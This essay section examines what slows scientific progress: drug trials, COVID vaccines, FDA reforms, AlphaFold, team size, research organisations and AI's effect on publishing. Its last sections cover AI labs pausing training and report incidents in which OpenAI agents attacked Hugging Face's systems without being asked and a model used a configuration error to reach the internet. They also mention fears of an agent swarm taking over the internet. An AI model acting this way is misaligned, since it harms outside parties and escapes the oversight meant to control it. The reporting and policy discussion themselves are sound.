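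In 2011 Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania published the case of a patient treated with a new version of CAR-T therapy. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months, which surprised the therapy's designers because the dose was so small. In a later trial, 82% of the children and young adults treated for a relapsed leukaemia went into complete remission. Five-year survival rose from 10–20% to about 55–60%, and the FDA approved the therapy in 2017.

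The CAR-T trials are strong evidence that small human trials can improve a drug. Existing immunology explained the failure, but researchers needed patients' blood to tell which of several possible failures had occurred. However, CAR-T is one successful field, and critics could reasonably ask how many small trials taught researchers nothing. Teslo's argument also works best when researchers can measure what a drug does in the body. They could count CAR-T cells in blood, but it is much harder to see what a dementia drug does in a living brain.

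Early trials are unusually expensive for their size. Researchers testing a cell therapy on a handful of patients often have to make it in a facility that meets the standards for mass-produced medicines, which can push the cost into the millions. Australia allows more flexible manufacturing for small trials under strict oversight. Most early trials there need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator, which can inspect or stop them.

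Teslo wants the United States to adopt a similar system for most first trials of ordinary small-molecule drugs. The FDA could still halt a trial and review riskier treatments in advance. In reports for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, she also proposes letting investigators choose which ethics board reviews their trial. She reports that sites in Australia start dosing about twice as fast as those in America, but her evidence comes from informal interviews with people in the industry.

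### The COVID-19 vaccines

The fastest recent example, which Amodei also uses, is the development of the Covid-19 vaccines. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus around 10 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and the final trial began on 27 July. The FDA authorised Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. Design took a few days out of about eleven months, and testing, manufacturing and review took the rest.

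Developing a vaccine normally takes ten years or longer, according to GAO. In May 2020 the US government set up Operation Warp Speed to fund and coordinate the work, and by the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion. The programme backed six vaccines built in three different ways, so that the failure of one method would not sink the whole effort. The main changes to the usual process were:

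| Step | Usual practice | COVID-19 vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Animal studies | Before the first human dose | Some ran alongside human trials, or companies used data from similar vaccines |
| Trial phases | One after another | Companies combined or overlapped them |
| Large-scale manufacturing | After a successful trial | Began during trials, sometimes at the government's financial risk |
| Safety follow-up | At least six months for a full licence | A median of two months for emergency authorisation |

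*Explaining Operation Warp Speed*, a fact sheet from the US health department, says the program ran vaccine development steps at the same time rather than skipping them, which raised the financial risk but not the risk of a bad product. GAO largely agreed, though at least half of the six companies had not finished certain animal safety and efficacy studies before their first human trials. One company had already done more than ten toxicology studies of the same type of vaccine and considered new ones unnecessary. All six tested their vaccines on a small group of people before moving to thousands.

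Paying for a factory before a trial finishes is expensive if the drug fails. At the average Phase III success rate of 57.8%, companies that did this for every drug would waste about 0.7 of a factory for each success, compared with about 0.2 at the 83.7% rate for osteoporosis. AI that picked better candidates would therefore make it cheaper to build factories during trials, so a higher success rate could indirectly save time. Teslo's separation of success from speed leaves out this effect.

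Money didn't remove every delay in supplying Covid-19 vaccines. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million they had contracted to supply by the end of March. Some waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that normally arrived within a week. The US government used emergency powers to give 18 supply contracts priority, sped up visas for foreign technicians and lent military staff to check quality.

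### Why slow diseases are different

The COVID-19 vaccines also had advantages that few other drugs share. Scientists had studied mRNA for decades, and they knew which protein to target from work on the related viruses that cause SARS and MERS, so they could design the vaccines quickly.

The virus was also spreading fast. In Pfizer's trial of about 44,000 people, 162 people on the placebo fell ill within a few months, compared with 8 on the vaccine. That is a 95% reduction, far larger than most drugs achieve, in an illness that appears soon after infection. The same trial would have taken much longer when fewer people were catching the virus, however good the vaccine was.

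Amodei's suggestion that two months would have been enough is hard to reconcile with the safety follow-up, which alone took two months. The FDA says that most side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks, so a regulator could perhaps have accepted a shorter follow-up. But early trials and the wait for participants to become infected would still have had to fit within the two months. Deliberately infecting volunteers might have shortened that wait, but many doctors considered the risk unacceptable.

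Operation Warp Speed mostly removed gaps between steps, which helps less with slow diseases. An osteoporosis trial that has to follow patients for four years still takes at least four years, even if every other step overlaps with it. Amodei's figure of a year per drug is plausible for infections and some cancers. For diseases that develop over years, it depends on finding surrogate endpoints that regulators trust.

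### What regulators have changed

The FDA has tried to shorten the beginning of the process. In September 2026, it opened applications for a pilot that pairs drug companies with research institutions that help them prepare an investigational new drug (IND) application (FDA, 2026). Reviewers will look at each part of the IND as the company finishes it, so that problems come up earlier. The agency says first human trials can take up to two years in the United States and finish much faster in China and Australia.

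The FDA suggested that clearer requirements at this stage could save 6 to 12 months, according to Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* (2026). China's regulator now offers a review of 30 working days for some innovative drugs, down from 60. Chinese hospitals can also recruit patients two to three times as fast, and China ran 39% of the world's registered trials in 2024. In Australia, companies can start dosing within five to six weeks, and the tax system refunds 43.5% of research costs.

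The FDA expects to choose only eight to ten pairs for the pilot by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications* (2026). National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* adds that the pilot keeps the 30-day review and the legal standards for letting a trial proceed. The United States has therefore not adopted the Australian system that Teslo recommends. Even a full year saved would be modest beside the eight years that follow, though it would matter more to a small company running out of money.

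Drug development usually pauses after each trial phase while the company analyses its data and plans a separate study. In April 2026 the FDA announced two trials that report safety signals and results to the agency as they happen, and asked for comments on a wider pilot. The FDA's *Agency unveils real-time trial proofs-of-concept and upcoming pilot program* (2026) says that immediate reporting could nearly eliminate these pauses and make trials continuous.

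The FDA's chief AI officer said the plan could save "months, if not years" (Bloomberg Law, *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI*, 2026). Both trials are in cancer (Tobolowsky and Valentine, *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, 2026). Cancer trials often produce early results that a reviewer can act on. In a dementia trial, the FDA could receive data every day and still have to wait years for a clear difference between the groups.

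The FDA is also changing the tests that come before human trials. In April 2025 it announced a plan to phase out many animal tests, starting with those for antibody drugs, in favour of computer models and laboratory-grown human tissue. It hopes to make animal studies the exception within three to five years. This could save months, but it will help only if the new tests predict results in humans at least as well as the animal tests they replace.

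In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI, the FDA asks companies to define the role of any model they use to support a claim about safety or effectiveness, and to show that the model is reliable enough for that role. The more a decision depends on the model, the more evidence the company has to provide. The guidance doesn't cover AI used to discover drugs, so a company can choose its molecule by any method, but the FDA will still ask for results from patients.

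## Teams, shared data and institutions

People who think poor coordination limits technology see many gaps like the one that delayed the use of bone density as a surrogate endpoint, where few people had a reason to pay for work that would benefit many. Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and its maker cannot easily charge them. Suppose a data set would cost $100 million to build and be worth $5 million to each of 50 laboratories. Together they would gain $250 million from it, but a laboratory that built it alone would lose $95 million. Nobody builds it unless a funder steps in or the laboratories share the cost. Measuring tools, shared software and common standards have the same problem.

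This explains how such gaps arise, but it doesn't show that they matter more than a shortage of ideas or of testing. AlphaFold is the best case for comparing the positions, because it offers some evidence for each.

### What AlphaFold needed

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at a crystal of the protein, can take months or years. In 2020 a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that AlphaFold could predict many shapes about as accurately as experiments, mainly from the order of the amino acids.

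DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that crystallographers started in 1971 with seven structures. By the late 1990s, leading journals required researchers to release the coordinates of any new structure they published. The archive's American managers put the average cost of solving a structure at about $100,000, so replacing the training data would have cost about $17 billion.

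The field also had a fair test in CASP, a contest that John Moult and colleagues have run every two years since 1994. They collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have worked out but not yet published, and teams try to predict those shapes. On the hardest proteins, the best score was about 40 out of 100 in 2016. DeepMind's first entry raised it to almost 60 in 2018, and its redesigned system scored 87 in 2020.

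The redesign combined several ideas. Biologists had known since the 1990s that if two positions in a protein tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded shape. DeepMind's network used attention, the core of the transformer, to detect such patterns in related proteins. It also kept its distance estimates consistent, since two points that are both close to a third must be fairly close to each other. When the team removed parts of the design one at a time, it found that many contributed to its accuracy. The 2021 paper has 34 authors, 19 of them credited equally.

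People who think ideas are scarce can point to the 2020 protein-structure prediction contest. About a hundred groups entered with the same public data, and the next-best group's typical error was about three times DeepMind's. After DeepMind outlined its method at the contest's conference, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built a similar system within months and came close to its accuracy. Apparently, the other groups had mainly lacked the design. People who stress engineering can reply that the design consisted of dozens of adjustments that a full-time team had found by trial and error. Computing power mattered less than usual, because the final training used the equivalent of 100 to 200 GPUs for a few weeks, though the published figure excludes earlier experiments.

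AlphaFold also supports the view that testing is the slow step. Crystallographers had already spent five decades doing the experiments, so DeepMind could check a new version against thousands of known protein structures in hours.

In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz and colleagues (2024) retrained an open copy of AlphaFold on 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the usual number, and it came close to full accuracy. The archive was therefore much larger than the network strictly needed. But even 10,000 structures would have cost about $1 billion, and nobody knew beforehand how many would be enough. Another group would probably have matched DeepMind's result a few years later, but it is hard to see how anyone could have done so without the archive.

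### The Human Genome Project

The Protein Data Bank grew out of thousands of separate decisions by laboratories, whereas the Human Genome Project was planned and coordinated on a much larger scale. The project ran from 1990 to 2003, had a budget of about $3 billion, and divided reading human DNA among 20 centres in six countries. In 1996 the centres agreed to put new sequence online within 24 hours.

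Rivalry also helped speed up the public project, which brought forward its schedule after the company Celera set out in 1998 to sequence the genome faster and more cheaply. Celera sold access to its data and restricted their use until the public project had sequenced the same genes. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams compared genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that the public project had sequenced first. Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most, yet she found that they reduced later research and product development on its genes by 20–30%. This is some of the best evidence that data-sharing rules affect progress, because the two groups of genes were otherwise largely similar.

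### Do large teams have fewer new ideas?

The burden of knowledge pushes researchers into larger teams, and both of these projects needed many people. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, asked whether that has a cost. They studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 and gave each a disruption score:

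D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If 60 later works cite only the paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its references, D is 0.4. A score near 1 means later researchers treat the paper as a new starting point, and a score near −1 means they treat it as an addition to earlier work.

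Wu and colleagues found that as teams grew from one person to 50, disruption fell by 70 percentiles for the typical paper, 50 for software and 30 for patents. People who wrote alone were as likely as teams of five to produce a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to produce a highly disruptive one. The pattern held when the researchers compared work by the same person in teams of different sizes. Small teams drew on older and less popular work, while large teams built on recent successes.

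Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, criticize the measure because reference lists have grown longer. The longer a paper's list, the more likely a later author is to cite something on it, which raises b and c and lowers D even if the paper is just as original. After adjusting for this, they found that the effect of team size was very small, and that above about eight authors, larger teams were slightly more disruptive.

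The original result is therefore weak evidence that large teams suppress new ideas. Even if it is correct, it doesn't give funders a good reason to break up large teams, because small and large teams choose different problems, and someone has to develop the ideas that small teams start. Brooks's arithmetic about communication is a more reliable reason to keep a team small.

### Focused research organisations

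Some projects are too large for a university laboratory, which depends on students who need papers of their own, and too unprofitable for a company. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* (Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, 2022) proposed focused research organisations for such projects. Each has perhaps 10 to 30 full-time staff, tens of millions of dollars and about five years to build one tool or data set, with milestones fixed in advance. It then closes, or continues as a company or a permanent nonprofit.

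Philanthropists have paid for most of them. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, funded the first two that Convergent Research set up, in 2021. Cultivarium makes tools for growing and engineering microbes that biologists cannot yet work with. E11 Bio wants to make it much cheaper to map the connections between brain cells. Mapping is slow because people have to correct mistakes made by the software that traces the cells. In 2025 E11 Bio reported that labelling mouse neurons with combinations of proteins that act like barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate.

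The focused research organisation (FRO) whose work is most widely used so far is probably the Lean FRO, founded in 2023 to maintain Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both used Lean to check proofs by their models. Lean fits the argument for such organisations well because no single mathematician had a reason to spend years improving it. However, the original idea came from Microsoft, where Lean began ten years before the FRO was founded.

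These results are promising but few, and most come from the organisations themselves. The format also suits problems where people already know what to build. Choosing the right tool itself takes a good idea, and a team with fixed milestones has little room to change direction if it chose badly. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation announced Tech Labs, a programme that would fund independent teams on a similar scale, so government funding may soon produce more results by which to judge the format.

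### Public programmes for AI in science

The largest public attempt to organise AI for science is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and robotic laboratories into one platform. The next month 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed agreements to take part. In February 2026 the department named 26 problems to work on. The order called for a first working version of the platform, applied to at least one problem, by late August.

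The Department of Energy says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within ten years. That would require growth of about 7% a year, whereas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling. A platform can remove delays in finding data and computing time, but most delays in drug development occur in trials that the department does not run. The National Science Foundation pays for many of the measurements that such a platform would use. The same administration proposed cutting the foundation's 2026 budget by more than half, though Congress rejected most of the cut.

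Other governments have begun with data or computing. In Britain, the OpenBind consortium plans to measure how more than 500,000 drug-like molecules attach to proteins, about 20 times as many as researchers have collected in 50 years. It aims to supply training data for AI models, as the Protein Data Bank did for AlphaFold. The European Union began a pilot called RAISE in November 2025, with €107 million to pool computing power, data and researchers. OpenBind's success will be the clearest to test, because anyone will be able to train a model on its data and see whether it predicts binding better. But better binding predictions help mainly with designing molecules, which drug companies already do well.

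### More papers, the same number of readers

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did, and they think it might also hold science back. In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), they note that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while no available measure of progress rose in proportion. They conclude that producing papers cannot be what limits science. They think the limit is understanding, because researchers have to read new results, judge them and fit them together. They compare AI tools that help people write more papers to extra lanes on a motorway where a toll booth causes the queue.

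In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) found that when a field publishes more papers each year, citations go increasingly to already famous papers and new work is less likely to become widely known, because overloaded readers fall back on what they know.

AI may also introduce errors into research. Kapoor and Narayanan found 294 papers in 17 fields with leakage, where information about the test answers gets into a model's training data and makes the model look more accurate than it is. Even accurate predictions can support a wrong theory, as Ptolemy's did for his Earth-centered model of the universe.

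The most direct evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But research using AI covered about 5% fewer topics, and researchers built on one another's work 22% less. Scientists who adopted AI may already have been more productive, so the threefold difference does not measure the effect of the tools. The narrowing is more informative, and plausibly occurs because AI works best where large datasets already exist.

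Peer review, in which researchers judge each other's work before publication, is under strain. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, received about 19,500 papers for its 2026 meeting, up from about 11,600 the year before. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI had written 21% of the reviews and 1% of the papers in full.

*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) examines about two million preprints, which are papers posted before review. After researchers began writing with AI, they posted a third to a half more papers. More complex writing used to go with a better chance of publication, but among AI-assisted papers it went with a worse one. Reviewers therefore have more papers to sort and have lost a quick, if unfair, way of guessing which ones deserve attention.

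One reply is that AI can review papers as well as write them. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues had an AI comment on about 20,000 reviews, pointing out vague or mistaken criticisms. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The gain was modest, but it came in reviewing, the step that Narayanan and Kapoor consider scarce. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were also fairly good critics.

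A second reply, to the paradox itself, is that whether science has slowed depends on how one measures progress, as the dispute over research productivity showed. Comparing the number of papers with growth has the same weakness.

Institutions can also cap submissions. The US National Institutes of Health now accepts at most six grant applications a year from each lead researcher, after some had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Narayanan and Kapoor place much of the blame on universities and funders that reward the number of papers. AI did not create those rewards, and it could help only if they change. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is most convincing for fields where checking is slow. In mathematics, where the proof checker Lean can reject a wrong proof, more output does less harm.

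### Slowing AI down on purpose

Coordination can also hold a technology back. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,171 signatures. They believe that automated AI research could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow it.

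That month a swarm of OpenAI's agents, working on a security test, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no one had asked them to. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

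Without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and has paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Amodei said the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

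In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei explains why he now supports slowing AI development. He thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so there was little to study. Now that there is more to study, he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet.

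The delays so far have been much shorter than a year. At its recent pace, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rises about 1.6 points in six weeks. A six-week delay would set Anthropic back by less than that, because it can keep improving existing models while it waits to train a new one.

Anthropic has also adopted a waiting period before it uses a new advanced model to help build its successors, to guard against self-sustaining acceleration. If a company produced a model every 120 days and each one helped build the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12%, and a 60- to 90-day wait by 50–75%. The real effect would be smaller, since staff could keep using the previous model. Anthropic chose 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90. He says the company may lengthen the period, and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used on its successor immediately.

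It may already be worth slowing the loop in which AI helps to improve AI. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices from the inside, and in November METR published findings that AI's help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, Global News reports. Most earlier figures for this effect had come from AI companies.

### Why one company struggles to slow down alone

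A pause in AI development is also a public good. Suppose a delay would cost one of five competing companies $1 billion and improve safety by an amount worth $300 million to each of them. Together they would gain $1.5 billion, but the company that waits would bear the full cost and gain only $300 million. If the other four carry on, the benefit shrinks further, because the fastest of them determines when the most advanced AI arrives.

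OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Outsiders can't easily see a delay. Amodei himself disclosed Anthropic's, Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Investors add pressure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and within weeks they briefly fell below the offer price. Global News treats the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of that pressure.

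Companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products. Amodei wants governments to allow limited exemptions for cooperation on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*

He does think one company can influence the others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls this a race to the top. When recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for some safety practice, he writes, the rivals often adopt it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example therefore draws other companies into a race towards more powerful AI as well as one towards safety.

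OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz writes that neither company has given them quite that much access, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious weakness, because a pause that nobody can check does little to reassure competitors.

### Limits that every company would share

On 30 November 2026 both companies published proposals. Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and rules for pacing the most advanced models. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful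 AI first.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed that AI companies agree on shared standards. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Diario TI points out that they did not say where the first threshold should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

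For a yardstick they favour perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for it a week earlier in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published the company's scores as logarithms, where lower is better. If they are natural logarithms, as is usual, each converts into the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token:

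| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Small gains in prediction have thus come with large jumps in ability, which is why he wants companies to agree on a limit before they reach it. He admits that companies test on different text, and that training a model to reason makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A shared limit would need a common test that outsiders run.

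A limit on American companies would not bind Chinese ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies could not learn from American models and methods. An American slowdown would slow them too, because they would have less to learn from. Going by past trends in Epoch AI's index, a company that gave up half of its training compute would lose only roughly four months, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If Chinese progress did not slow at all, that loss would be more than half of the American lead. The loss would also grow over time if the company had to cut its experiments as well as its final training runs.
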